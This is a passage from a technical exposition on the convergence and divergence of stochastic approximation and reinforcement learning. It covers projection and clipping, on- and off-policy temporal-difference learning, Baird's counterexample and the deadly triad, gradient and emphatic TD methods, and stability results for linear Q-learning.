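The conclusion is still only almost sure boundedness, which does not rule out an infinite mean square. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the average update is $-x$ and the data come from a queue. The parameter converges to zero with probability one, but its mean square goes to infinity if the load on the queue exceeds one half.

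### Forcing the iterates to stay bounded

Many programs make boundedness automatic. After each update, they move the parameters to the nearest point of a fixed region, usually a ball or a box:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_n + \alpha_n H(x_n, Y_{n+1})\bigr).$$

Projecting the parameters onto a bounded region guarantees a known bound for any data and any step size, but it also changes the mean ODE to $\dot x = h(x) + \xi(t)$. The reflection term $\xi$ is zero inside the region, and on the boundary it cancels the part of $h$ that points outwards. The parameters can therefore come to rest at a boundary point where $h$ is not zero.

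Projecting onto a region that is too small gives a wrong answer. The rule $h(x) = 10 - x$ should converge to 10, but when projected onto the interval from −5 to 5 it stops at 5. Projection can also hide instability. With $h(x) = x$, the parameter would diverge without projection, but on the same interval it settles at −5 or 5, which looks like convergence on a plot.

Even a large region around the right answer can create a false resting point. Take $h(x) = Ax$ with

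$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 7 & -3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix is Hurwitz, so without projection the mean ODE converges to zero from every start. If projection restricts both parameters to the range from $-R$ to $R$, however, they can get stuck at the corner $(R, R)$, where the update is $(R, 4R)$ and points outwards in both coordinates. Nearby starts end up at the same corner, and increasing $R$ doesn't help. In a disc centred on zero, the projected ODE converges to zero. On the boundary of the chosen region, $h$ must never point straight out. A convex sublevel set of a Lyapunov function has this property if $\dot V < 0$ on its boundary, but using one requires finding the function first.

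According to Liu and colleagues, analysing the reflection term typically takes strong domain knowledge. They describe Yu's 2015 convergence proof for emphatic temporal-difference learning, another off-policy method. Yu first projected the parameters onto a ball of "properly chosen radius", then showed that the difference between the projected and original iterates vanishes. That comparison requires a negative definite matrix, so it doesn't work for gradient temporal-difference learning. For that method, a 2017 analysis used projection or regularization, which biased the limit.

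Another option is to reset the parameters to a fixed starting point whenever they leave the region. The solution must then lie inside the region, so one again has to know roughly where it is. A variant removes this requirement by enlarging the region after every reset, but the parameters then stay bounded only if the resets eventually stop, which has to be proved separately.

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update instead of the parameters. It can prevent the kind of divergence seen with the quartic loss. With gradients clipped to the range from −1 to 1 and step sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, iterates starting at 3 move to 2, 1.5 and 1.17 and then converge to zero. But clipping alone doesn't imply boundedness, because with these step sizes a constant gradient of size 1 moves the parameter by about 14 in a million updates and eventually past any limit.

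Clipping can also move the resting point. Suppose the true gradient is $x$ and the noise is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so that its mean is zero. Clipping each noisy gradient to $[-2, 2]$ shrinks the rare large values, and the average update then vanishes at $x \approx 0.78$ instead of zero. A clipped update is also bounded, so its rescaled limit is zero, as for $-x/(1+|x|)$. A rule that passed the Borkar-Meyn test before clipping therefore fails it afterwards, and proving that the clipped rule stays bounded requires a Lyapunov function or some other argument.

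## Temporal-difference learning: a worked proof and a worked divergence

Linear temporal-difference learning estimates the values of a fixed policy with an update that is linear in the parameters, so whether the parameters stay bounded depends on one matrix. That matrix depends on how often each state appears in the data. It is always stable with on-policy data but may be unstable with off-policy data.

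### The average update

The method describes each state $s$ by a vector of numbers $\phi(s)$, its features, and estimates the state's value as $\phi(s)^\top w$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the parameters change by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\,\phi(s')^\top w - \phi(s)^\top w\bigr]\,\phi(s).$$

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the bootstrapped target and the present estimate. Averaging over the data gives $h(w) = Aw + b$, with

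$$A = \Phi^\top D(\gamma P - I)\Phi, \qquad b = \Phi^\top D\,\bar r.$$

- $\Phi$ has one row per state, containing that state's features, so $\Phi w$ lists all the estimates.
- $P$ holds the probabilities $p(s,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the evaluated policy.
- $D$ is diagonal, and its entry $d(s)$ is the fraction of updates that take place at state $s$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\bar r$ the list of expected rewards.

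If $w^*$ is an equilibrium, then $h(w) = A(w - w^*)$.

$P$ depends on the policy under evaluation, and $D$ depends on the data. In on-policy learning, the two match because $d$ is the stationary distribution of $P$, the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. In off-policy learning, the ratio $\rho$ from the previous section corrects for the choice of action, so $P$ is still that of the policy under evaluation, but $D$ still reflects the policy that collected the data.

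### Why on-policy learning is stable

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that on-policy sampling makes $A$ negative definite. For any $w$, let $v = \Phi w$ and define its squared norm as $\|v\|_D^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2$.

1. By the definition of $A$, $w^\top Aw = \gamma\,v^\top DPv - \|v\|_D^2$.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $v^\top DPv \le \|v\|_D\,\|Pv\|_D$.
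3. Each entry of $Pv$ is an average of $v$ over next states, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Therefore
$$\|Pv\|_D^2 \le \sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}p(s,s')\,v(s')^2 = \sum_{s'}\Bigl[\sum_s d(s)\,p(s,s')\Bigr]v(s')^2.$$
4. **This step uses the stationary distribution.** If $d$ is stationary, the square bracket equals $d(s')$, so $\|Pv\|_D \le \|v\|_D$.
5. Combining these gives
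$$w^\top Aw \le -(1-\gamma)\,\|\Phi w\|_D^2.$$

The right side is negative for every non-zero $w$ if $d(s) > 0$ for every state and the columns of $\Phi$ are linearly independent. The squared distance $\|w - w^*\|^2$ is then a Lyapunov function for the mean ODE. $A$ is also Hurwitz, so the update passes the Borkar-Meyn test. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the update converges with probability one when the data come from one endless trajectory and the step sizes diminish suitably.

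The limit is usually not the best fit the features allow. Its error in the norm $\|\cdot\|_D$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest possible error. A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper factor, $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ for this version of the method. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that lowers the factor from 100 to about 7.

The proof also assumes that the estimates are linear in $w$ and that the policy is fixed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator, somewhat contrived by their own account, whose parameters diverge even with on-policy data. If the policy changes with the estimates, the weights may never settle, but Gordon showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular on-policy algorithms still end up in a bounded region.

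### Linearly dependent features

In practice, features are often linearly dependent, so some non-zero vector $n$ satisfies $\Phi n = 0$. The inequality in step 5 gives no decrease along $n$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remarked that they had assumed linear independence only to simplify the proof.

Linearly dependent features do no harm when the number of states is finite. Every update is a multiple of some $\phi(s)$, and $\phi(s)^\top n = 0$ for every state, so no update changes the component of $w$ along $n$. In the remaining directions the proof applies as before. For example, suppose there is a single state with reward 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, and its value is estimated as $w_1 + w_2$. The sum converges to 10 while the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays fixed, so $w$ converges to $(5,5)$ from $(0,0)$ and to $(8,2)$ from $(3,-3)$.

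Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, gave what they describe as the first proof of almost sure convergence without the independence assumption. They analyze the bounded invariant sets of the mean ODE and conclude that the weights converge to a bounded set whose members all give the same value estimates. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) adds convergence rates for the mean squared error, including for the undiscounted problem of estimating average reward, where the factor $1-\gamma$ in step 5 would be zero.

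### Breaking the stationary step

Now take two states with value estimates $w$ and $2w$. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The true values are zero, and $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

If a program updates only state 1, the target is $2\gamma w$ and the estimate is $w$, so each update multiplies $w$ by $1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)$. For $\gamma$ above ½, raising $w$ to close the gap raises the target by more than the estimate. Hanna uses this example in lecture slides with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, starting from $w = 10$. The first update gives 10.98, and after 100 updates $w$ is roughly 115,000.

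Since there is only one parameter, $A$ is a single number, and it has to be negative for stability:

| Share of updates at state 1 | $A$ | At $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the stationary distribution) | $-4(1-\gamma)$ | −0.04 |
| ½ | $3\gamma - 2.5$ | 0.47 |
| 1 | $2\gamma - 1$ | 0.98 |

With equal sampling, the average update diverges when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. The proof fails at step 4 because only half of the updates are at state 2, but every transition arrives there, so the square bracket is 1 for that state while $d$ is ½. The estimates $(w, 2w)$ have a squared size of $2.5w^2$, and the next-state estimates $(2w, 2w)$ have a squared size of $4w^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the average update diverges even if state 1 receives only 4% of the updates, because an update there pushes $w$ away from zero much more strongly than an update at state 2 pulls it back.

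In a shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report more generally that, for any stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, the method diverges for some Markov chain with that stationary distribution and some set of linear features.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

One might blame the example on having too few parameters or on neglecting a state. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, published a counterexample that rules out both explanations. A widely taught version has seven states, eight parameters and zero rewards. The estimates are

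$$v_i = 2w_i + w_8 \quad (i = 1,\dots,6), \qquad v_7 = w_7 + 2w_8.$$

The evaluated policy always moves to state 7, while all seven states appear equally often in the data. The eight parameters can represent any state values, including the true ones.

The average update reduces to two equations if $w_1,\dots,w_6$ start out equal. Write $v$ for the common estimate of the first six states and $u$ for that of state 7. Then

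$$7\dot v = -10v + (12\gamma - 2)u, \qquad 7\dot u = -12v + (17\gamma - 5)u.$$

The matrix of coefficients has determinant $26(1-\gamma)$, which is positive, and trace $17\gamma - 15$. The trace is positive, and the system therefore unstable, when $\gamma$ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the step size is 0.01, and every parameter starts at 1 except $w_7$, which starts at 10. Then 1,000 average updates raise the estimate for state 7 from 12 to about 680.

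The name "deadly triad" refers to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. The rule of thumb in Stanford University's *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, is that any two are fine but all three together may be unstable. The two-state example shows what happens without each of them:

- With a separate table entry for each state, raising the estimate for state 1 no longer raises its target. Both estimates converge to zero if the program keeps updating both states.
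- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed sum of rewards, which is zero, so each update shrinks $w$.
- With on-policy data, almost all updates take place at state 2, where each one multiplies $w$ by 0.996 (at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$).

The counterexamples prove that no general convergence theorem can cover all three ingredients together, even for linear estimates in a tiny problem. They don't show that the combination usually diverges. Baird's problem, for example, converges for $\gamma$ below 15/17.

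*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) shows that the unmodified method converges if the chain is reversible and $\gamma$ is small enough. In a reversible chain, moves from $i$ to $j$ are as frequent in the long run as moves from $j$ to $i$. For each pair of connected states, consider the ratio of the transition probability from $i$ to $j$ to the one from $j$ to $i$. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which this ratio differs between the evaluated chain and the one that produces the data. If $\gamma < 2/(c+1)$, the parameters converge with probability one.

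That margin is narrow for typical discount factors. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the ratios may differ by 22%, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ by only 2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A lemma in the same paper, which doesn't require reversibility, certifies the equally sampled two-state chain for $\gamma$ below 2/3 with any features. With the features above, learning doesn't diverge for $\gamma$ up to 5/6.

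### Descending a loss instead

The known repairs keep all three ingredients and change the update so that a certificate exists again. Baird's repair was to follow the full gradient of the squared temporal-difference error, including the part that comes through the target, which makes the loss the Lyapunov function.

But these methods are biased when transitions are random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains why this happens with a closely related loss. One sampled next state gives an unbiased target, but squaring the error adds the target's variance to the loss. Minimizing that loss therefore also pushes the value estimates of possible next states closer together. Avoiding this requires two independent samples of the next state, which a simulator can provide but a recorded trajectory usually can't. Overmars and colleagues add that these methods converge slowly.

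Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, avoid the double sampling with an auxiliary parameter vector $y$. In the version known as GTD2, the mean ODE for $y$ and the error $e = w - w^*$ is

$$\dot y = -Cy + Ae, \qquad \dot e = -A^\top y, \qquad C = \Phi^\top D\Phi.$$

With $V = \tfrac12(\|y\|^2 + \|e\|^2)$, the cross terms in $\dot V$ cancel, which leaves $\dot V = -y^\top Cy \le 0$ whatever the signs of $A$'s eigenvalues. By LaSalle's principle, trajectories converge to the set where $y = 0$ and $Ae = 0$. If $A$ is nonsingular, which Lee and colleagues list as a standard assumption, this set contains only the origin.

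GTD2 needs twice as many parameters as plain temporal-difference (TD) learning and can be very slow. In the two-state example with equal sampling and $\gamma = 0.99$, its slowest component decays at rate 0.092, while plain TD diverges. But with on-policy data, the rate is 0.0004 for GTD2 and 0.04 for plain TD.

A variant called TDC (temporal-difference learning with gradient correction) adds a correction to the plain update and usually gives $y$ a larger step size than $w$. When the two step sizes are far apart, TDC's rate in the on-policy two-state example is again 0.0004, so the description of TDC in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as nearly as fast as the plain method doesn't hold for every problem. The same paper proves that TDC converges with eligibility traces, without the projection that earlier proofs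 needed.

*Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning* (Lim and Lee, 2023) shows that TDC can also work with one shared step-size schedule if the update of $w$ is multiplied by a small enough factor. In the equally sampled example, the factor must be below 5.3. This bound depends on $A$, which the learner doesn't know.

All these methods except Baird's have the same equilibrium as plain temporal-difference learning, and off-policy this equilibrium can fit the true values poorly. Suppose leaving state 1 gives a reward of 1, so that the true values are 1 and 0. With equal sampling, the best fit is $w = 0.2$. The equilibrium is $w^* = -0.5/A$, which is −1.06 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and −25 at $\gamma = 0.84$, where $A$ is close to zero. GTD2 converges to this equilibrium in both cases. The on-policy error bound does not apply here, since its proof also relies on step 4.

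### Reweighting the states

Emphatic temporal-difference learning repairs step 4 more directly. It replaces $D$ with a diagonal matrix whose entries $f(s)$ satisfy

$$f(s') = d(s') + \gamma\sum_s f(s)\,p(s,s').$$

A state thus gets more weight if the evaluated policy often reaches it from other heavily weighted states. Let $F$ be the diagonal matrix of the new weights $f(s)$. The matrix $F(\gamma P - I)$ has nonnegative off-diagonal entries, its row for state $s$ sums to $-(1-\gamma)f(s)$, and its column for $s$ sums to $-d(s)$. Because all these sums are negative, the matrix is negative definite by diagonal dominance, and squared distance is again a Lyapunov function.

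In the equally sampled example at $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights are 0.5 for state 1 and 99.5 for state 2, and $A$ changes from 0.47 to −3.49. With the reward of 1, the equilibrium is $w = 0.14$, much closer to the best fit than −1.06.

The method needs only one extra number, a running trace that estimates the weights:

$$F_t = 1 + \gamma\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1}.$$

The drawback is high variance, for the same reason as with off-policy eligibility traces. In Baird's problem, where $\rho$ is 7 with probability 1/7 and 0 otherwise, the mean of $F_t$ converges to 100, but the mean of $F_t^2$ grows by a factor of about 6.9 per step. Convergence with probability one still holds in theory, but single updates can be enormous.

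### Regularization and backstepping

A simpler remedy is to shrink the parameters slightly at every update, which replaces $A$ with $A - \eta I$. In the equally sampled example, any $\eta$ above 0.47 restores the certificate, but it also moves the equilibrium. With the reward of 1, the equilibrium becomes $0.5/(\eta - 0.47)$, which is 16.7 for $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.94 for $\eta = 1$. Knowing that the method is stable isn't enough to judge which of these answers is reasonable.

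Shrinking only the auxiliary vector $y$ of a gradient method avoids the bias, because $y$ is already zero at the solution. TDRC, a regularized form of TDC, does this but adds a setting. Lee and colleagues instead let a penalty's weight fade over time. Their two regularized variants of GTD2 tended to converge faster than GTD2 on 5,000 randomly generated problems.

Lim and Lee reversed the usual order of work. They first designed a stable differential equation using backstepping, a technique from nonlinear control, and then derived the learning rule from it. In the notation above, they start from

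$$\dot y = -(C + \eta A)\,y + Ae$$

and are free to choose the equation for $e$. If $e$ were equal to $\eta y$, the terms in $A$ would cancel and $y$ would decay. So they define the discrepancy $z = e - \eta y$, which turns the first equation into $\dot y = -Cy + Az$, and choose the update of $w$ so that $\dot z = -A^\top y$. Then $\|y\|^2 + \|z\|^2$ never increases, for any $\eta$, and LaSalle's principle gives convergence as before.

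With $\eta = 0$ the method is GTD2. For other values of $\eta$, $y$ and $z$ follow the same equations as $y$ and $e$ in GTD2, so the average dynamics have the same eigenvalues and long-run rate. Any advantage over GTD2 must come from the early phase or the noise.

The experiments fit that reading. Lim and Lee compared five values of $\eta$ on five small problems, with 100 runs each. Setting $\eta = 0.5$ gave the best results on four problems, and GTD2 did best on Baird's problem, but the gaps were small. On Boyan's chain, a standard test problem, the average error was 1.41 for $\eta = 0.5$ and 1.45 for GTD2, with a reported spread of about 0.64 for both.

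## Q-learning: from tables to neural networks

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 dissertation, looks for the best policy instead of evaluating a fixed one. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the program updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

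The target in Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the program takes, so the method usually learns off-policy. A few lines of algebra prove that the estimates stay bounded when each state-action pair has its own table entry, but they may diverge when the pairs share parameters.

### A table stays bounded whatever the data

Suppose all rewards lie in $[0,1]$, the discount factor is 0.9, no step size exceeds 1, and every entry of the Q-table starts in $[0,10]$. If all entries are in $[0,10]$ before an update, the target is at least 0 and at most $1 + 0.9\times10 = 10$. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target, so it also lies in $[0,10]$, and the other entries don't change. By induction, the whole table stays in $[0,10]$.

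The proof makes no assumption about the data, which may be correlated, off-policy or chosen by an adversary. It requires step sizes of at most 1, because a larger step can overshoot the target. For example, a step size of 1.5 moves an entry of 10 past a target of 0 to −5. The proof does not establish convergence, since an entry that never receives an update keeps its starting value.

Convergence follows from a contraction. Let $H(Q)$ be the table of expected targets, and measure distance by the largest absolute difference between entries, the sup norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. If two tables differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their maxima over actions also differ by at most $\delta$, so $H$ shrinks distances by the factor $\gamma$. But each step updates only one entry. If a fraction $d(s,a)$ of updates goes to the pair $(s,a)$, the average update with step size 1 moves the table to

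$$\bar F(Q) = D\,H(Q) + (I-D)\,Q,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these fractions. At each pair, the difference between two tables becomes at most $d\gamma + (1-d) = 1 - d(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference before the update. The rarest pair determines the factor. If its frequency is 0.05, the factor is $1 - 0.05\times0.1 = 0.995$, and it takes about 138 average updates to guarantee that the error halves.

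### Smoothing the sup norm

Turning this contraction into an error bound for noisy updates requires a smooth function of the error, because noise doesn't cancel at a kink, as the example with $|x|$ showed. The squared sup norm has kinks. If two entries both have error 1, and noise raises one and lowers the other by 0.01, half the squared sup norm rises from 0.5 to about 0.51, whichever entry goes up.

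The sum of squared errors is smooth, but it may increase even without noise. Suppose state 1 leads to itself and state 2 leads to state 1, with one action in each, equally frequent updates and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the errors are 1 and 0.45, the average update lowers the first in proportion to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and raises the second in proportion to $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$. Half the sum of squares changes in proportion to $1 \times (-0.1) + 0.45 \times 0.45$, or about $+0.10$.

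Chen and Maguluri combine the two functions in a generalized Moreau envelope:

$$M(x) = \min_u \Bigl\{\tfrac12\|u\|_\infty^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\theta}\|x-u\|_s^2\Bigr\}.$$

Here $x$ is the error, $\|\cdot\|_s$ is a norm with a smooth square, such as the Euclidean norm, and $\theta > 0$ controls the amount of smoothing. The minimization replaces $x$ with a nearby vector $u$ that has a smaller sup norm, and adds a penalty for the distance between them. With the Euclidean norm, the best $u$ lowers the largest errors to a common level. For errors $(1,1)$ and $\theta = 0.1$, that level is 0.952 and $M = 0.476$, close to half the squared sup norm, which is 0.5. The noise described above now raises $M$ by only $0.01^2/\theta = 0.001$.

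A smaller $\theta$ keeps $M$ closer to the sup norm but increases its curvature, which is at most $1/\theta$ in the Euclidean norm. For a table with $n$ entries, half the squared sup norm is at least $(1+\theta/n)M$ and at most $(1+\theta)M$. Converting between the two with these bounds uses up part of the contraction. With 20 equally frequent pairs and a contraction factor of 0.995, $\theta$ must be below about 0.0106 for any contraction to remain. Choosing $\theta = 0.005$ leaves roughly half of the original margin of 0.005, and the curvature can be as high as 200.

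The smoothness inequality for one noisy update then gives three terms:

- The average update lowers $M$ by at least $2\varphi\alpha_k M$, where $\varphi$ is the margin left after the conversion (0.0026 in the example).
- The noise contributes a term proportional to $\alpha_k$, which averages to zero if the samples are independent.
- The squared length of the step adds at most $\alpha_k^2$ times a multiple of $M$ plus a constant.

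If the step size is small enough, half of the decrease in the first term cancels the part of the third that grows with $M$, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[M(x_{k+1})] \le (1-\varphi\alpha_k)\,\mathbb E[M(x_k)] + C\alpha_k^2.$$

Applying this repeatedly with a constant step size $\alpha$ gives Chen and Maguluri's bound for Q-learning. Let $d_{\min}$ be the frequency of the rarest pair, $Q^*$ the optimal table, and $c_1, c_2$ numerical constants. Then

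$$\mathbb E\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty^2 \le c_1\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty^2\Bigl(1-\tfrac{d_{\min}(1-\gamma)\alpha}{2}\Bigr)^k + \frac{c_2\log n}{d_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl(\|Q^*\|_\infty+1\bigr)^2\alpha.$$

The error floor can be very high. With $d_{\min} = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$, 20 state-action pairs and true values of up to 10, it is about 14.5 million times $c_2\alpha$. The induction at the start of this section already bounds the squared error by 100, so if $c_2$ were 1, the new bound would be tighter only for step sizes below about 0.000007.

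The bound guarantees an average error of $\epsilon$ after a number of samples proportional to $\epsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}d_{\min}^{-3}$, up to logarithms. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 100,000. Chen and Maguluri acknowledge that the bound doesn't match the known lower bound for the problem. Their method works for any contracting update, so it doesn't use special properties of Q-learning, such as the table staying bounded. Matching the lower bound requires a more specialized analysis and changes to the algorithm that reduce its variance.

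### Why projection destroys the contraction

Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table. Linear Q-learning instead estimates $Q(s,a)$ as $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, with the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top w - \phi(s,a)^\top w\bigr]\,\phi(s,a).$$

An equilibrium $w$ of the average update solves the projected Bellman equation. This means that if we compute the expected targets using $w$ and fit the features to them by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs, we get the same $w$ back.

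Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, trace the possible divergence to a mismatch of norms. The Bellman operator $H$ contracts in the sup norm. The fit, or projection, never increases a weighted Euclidean norm, but it can increase the sup norm. In their example with two states and two actions, action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. The only feature takes the values below, and each reward equals the feature's value.

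| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the program chooses both actions equally often, $\gamma = 0.9$, and two positive weights differ by 1. Their estimates differ by at most 4. The Bellman operator reduces the largest difference to 3.6, but the projection then increases it to 4.32. Each fit to new targets therefore multiplies differences in $w$ by 1.08, and any positive weight goes to infinity. Positive weights also diverge for every other discount factor above 5/6.

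For $\gamma = 0.9$, the projected Bellman equation has no solution in this example. The equation is $w = 1 + 1.08w$ for positive $w$ and $w = 1 + 0.54w$ for negative $w$. The first gives $w = -12.5$ and the second gives $w \approx 2.17$, so neither solution has the sign its equation assumes.

Some approximators never increase sup-norm distances. As *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) recounts, Gordon identified a class that preserves the contraction because each fitted value is an average of targets. The simplest case is sorting states into bins and giving each bin one value. In the example above, the fitted value for state 2 and action 2 is a weighted sum of the four targets, but it isn't an average because the weights add up to 1.44 instead of 1.

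### Exploration that keeps linear Q-learning bounded

The example diverges because of how the program chooses its actions. When $w$ is positive, action 2 has the highest estimate in both states. If the program chooses action 1 with probability $q$, the average update is $Aw + b$ with $b > 0$ and

$$A = 0.8q^2 + 2.8q(1-q) - 1.6(1-q)^2.$$

For $q = \tfrac12$ this is $+0.5$, and $w$ diverges. It is negative whenever $q$ is below 1/3. With $q = 0.05$, $A$ is about −1.31 and $w$ settles near 11.3, where the action with the highest estimate is also the optimal one. (For negative $w$, the average update always points upwards.)

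The reason is that a program is nearly on-policy when it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The maximum in the target is then usually the estimate for the action it takes next. If the policy were fixed, this would be ordinary temporal-difference learning with on-policy data, where the matrix is negative definite.

But the policy changes with $w$, and a strictly greedy policy changes abruptly when two estimates cross. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, therefore uses a smooth rule, which he calls a modified Gibbs policy. It is a softmax, which favours actions with higher estimates, mixed with a small share $\varepsilon$ of random actions. In a version that Liu and colleagues use, the program takes action $a$ with probability

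$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{number of actions}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(\kappa_w\phi(s,a)^\top w)}{\sum_b\exp(\kappa_w\phi(s,b)^\top w)}, \qquad \kappa_w = \frac{\kappa_0}{\max(1,\|w\|)}.$$

Dividing by $\|w\|$ makes the policy depend only on the direction of $w$ once $w$ is large, so the average update has a well-defined limit far from the origin, as the Borkar-Meyn rescaling test requires. In the example with $\kappa_0 = 5$, the softmax picks action 2 in state 1 with probability 99.3% for every $w$ above 1. With a fixed $\kappa$, that probability would approach 100% as $w$ grows.

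Meyn proved that the iterates are ultimately bounded with probability one. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2024 journal version of his paper covers step sizes proportional to $n^{-\nu}$ with $\tfrac12 < \nu \le 1$, and a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers added a mean-square bound. Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper proves how fast the parameters approach a bounded ball, for $\nu$ above 2/3. At $\nu = 0.9$, the distance to the ball falls faster than $n^{-\zeta}$ for every $\zeta$ below 0.175. High-probability bounds need different step sizes, which shrink slightly faster than $1/n$.

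The 2026 proof assumes finitely many states and actions, linearly independent features, and a chain that can reach every state under random actions and has no fixed period. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be small enough and $\kappa_0$ large enough. These thresholds depend on the problem, and the theorem only shows that they exist, so a user can't easily check whether a given setting qualifies.

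Liu and colleagues say that linear Q-learning is unstable because standard policies become too greedy as the parameters grow, and that the scaled temperature prevents this. That explanation fits poorly with their theorem, which requires a near-greedy policy, and with the example, which diverges when the program explores too much. The scaling seems to matter more because it keeps the policy from changing abruptly at large $w$.

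### Why the proofs give a set and not a point

These proofs measure distance from zero, not from a solution. Their main inequality is

$$w^\top h(w) \le -C_1\|w\|^2 + C_2,$$

where $h$ is the average update. It implies that $w$ moves inwards on average when it is large, but not when $\|w\|$ is below $\sqrt{C_2/C_1}$. The extended Robbins-Siegmund theorem therefore gives convergence only to a bounded set.

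There may be several solutions, so measuring distance from one wouldn't help in general. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) constructs a two-parameter example whose features can represent the true values exactly. The projected Bellman equation still has two solutions under the greedy policy, and also under Meyn's rule when $\varepsilon$ is small and $\kappa_0$ is large. In ten simulated runs from the same starting point, nine converged to one solution and one approached the other. A bound on the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs end with the same policy.

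Minimizing the squared Bellman error by gradient descent, as Baird proposed, doesn't remove the problem either. Mehta and Meyn again find an example with two local minima.

### Freezing and truncating the target

Many programs compute the target from a target network, a copy of the estimates that stays fixed for many updates. Between copies, the program solves a regression problem with fixed targets, which is stable for small step sizes. Chen and colleagues show that using a target network is enough to stabilize Q-learning on Baird's original example, which has 14 state-action pairs and 14 linearly independent features. These features can represent any table, so the projection has no effect and the update is still a contraction.

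In general, a target network only slows the divergence. In the one-feature example, if each regression runs to completion, each copy of the weights into the target network still multiplies differences in $w$ by 1.08.

Chen and colleagues therefore also truncate the estimates in the target to $[-R, R]$ with $R = 1/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards in $[0,1]$, the true values lie in this range, so truncation doesn't exclude them. Each target is then at most $1 + \gamma R = R$ in size. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, each update with step size $\alpha \le 1$ adds at most $\alpha R$ to the length of $w$. The algorithm restarts each regression from zero, so after $K$ updates per copy the length of $w$ is at most $\alpha KR$, whatever the data.

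The theorem goes further and bounds the error. After $T$ copies, the expected sup-norm error of the truncated estimates is at most

$$\gamma^T\|\hat Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty + (\text{regression error}) + \frac{\mathcal E}{1-\gamma}.$$

More updates with smaller steps make the regression error as small as desired, but the approximation error $\mathcal E$ remains. This is the largest error from fitting and truncating one set of targets, over all estimates within the truncation range. It is zero if the features can represent every table. The theorem also requires tiny step sizes, below about 0.00008 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

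The last term is often too large to be useful. Truncated estimates are always within $2/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values, so the bound is informative only when $\mathcal E$ is below 2. In the one-feature example, rewards go up to 4, so the truncation level at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 40. Without sampling noise, $w$ converges to about 12.3 and the largest error is about 23. Here $\mathcal E$ is 14.4, so the theorem allows an error of 144, even though truncation alone limits it to 80. The greedy policy is still optimal, though the error bound doesn't imply this.

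The guarantee has the advantage of allowing fixed exploration. Earlier convergence proofs for unmodified linear Q-learning often required what Chen and colleagues call a negative drift assumption, which they argue can hold only if the discount factor is extremely small.

### Deep networks: large errors that often shrink again

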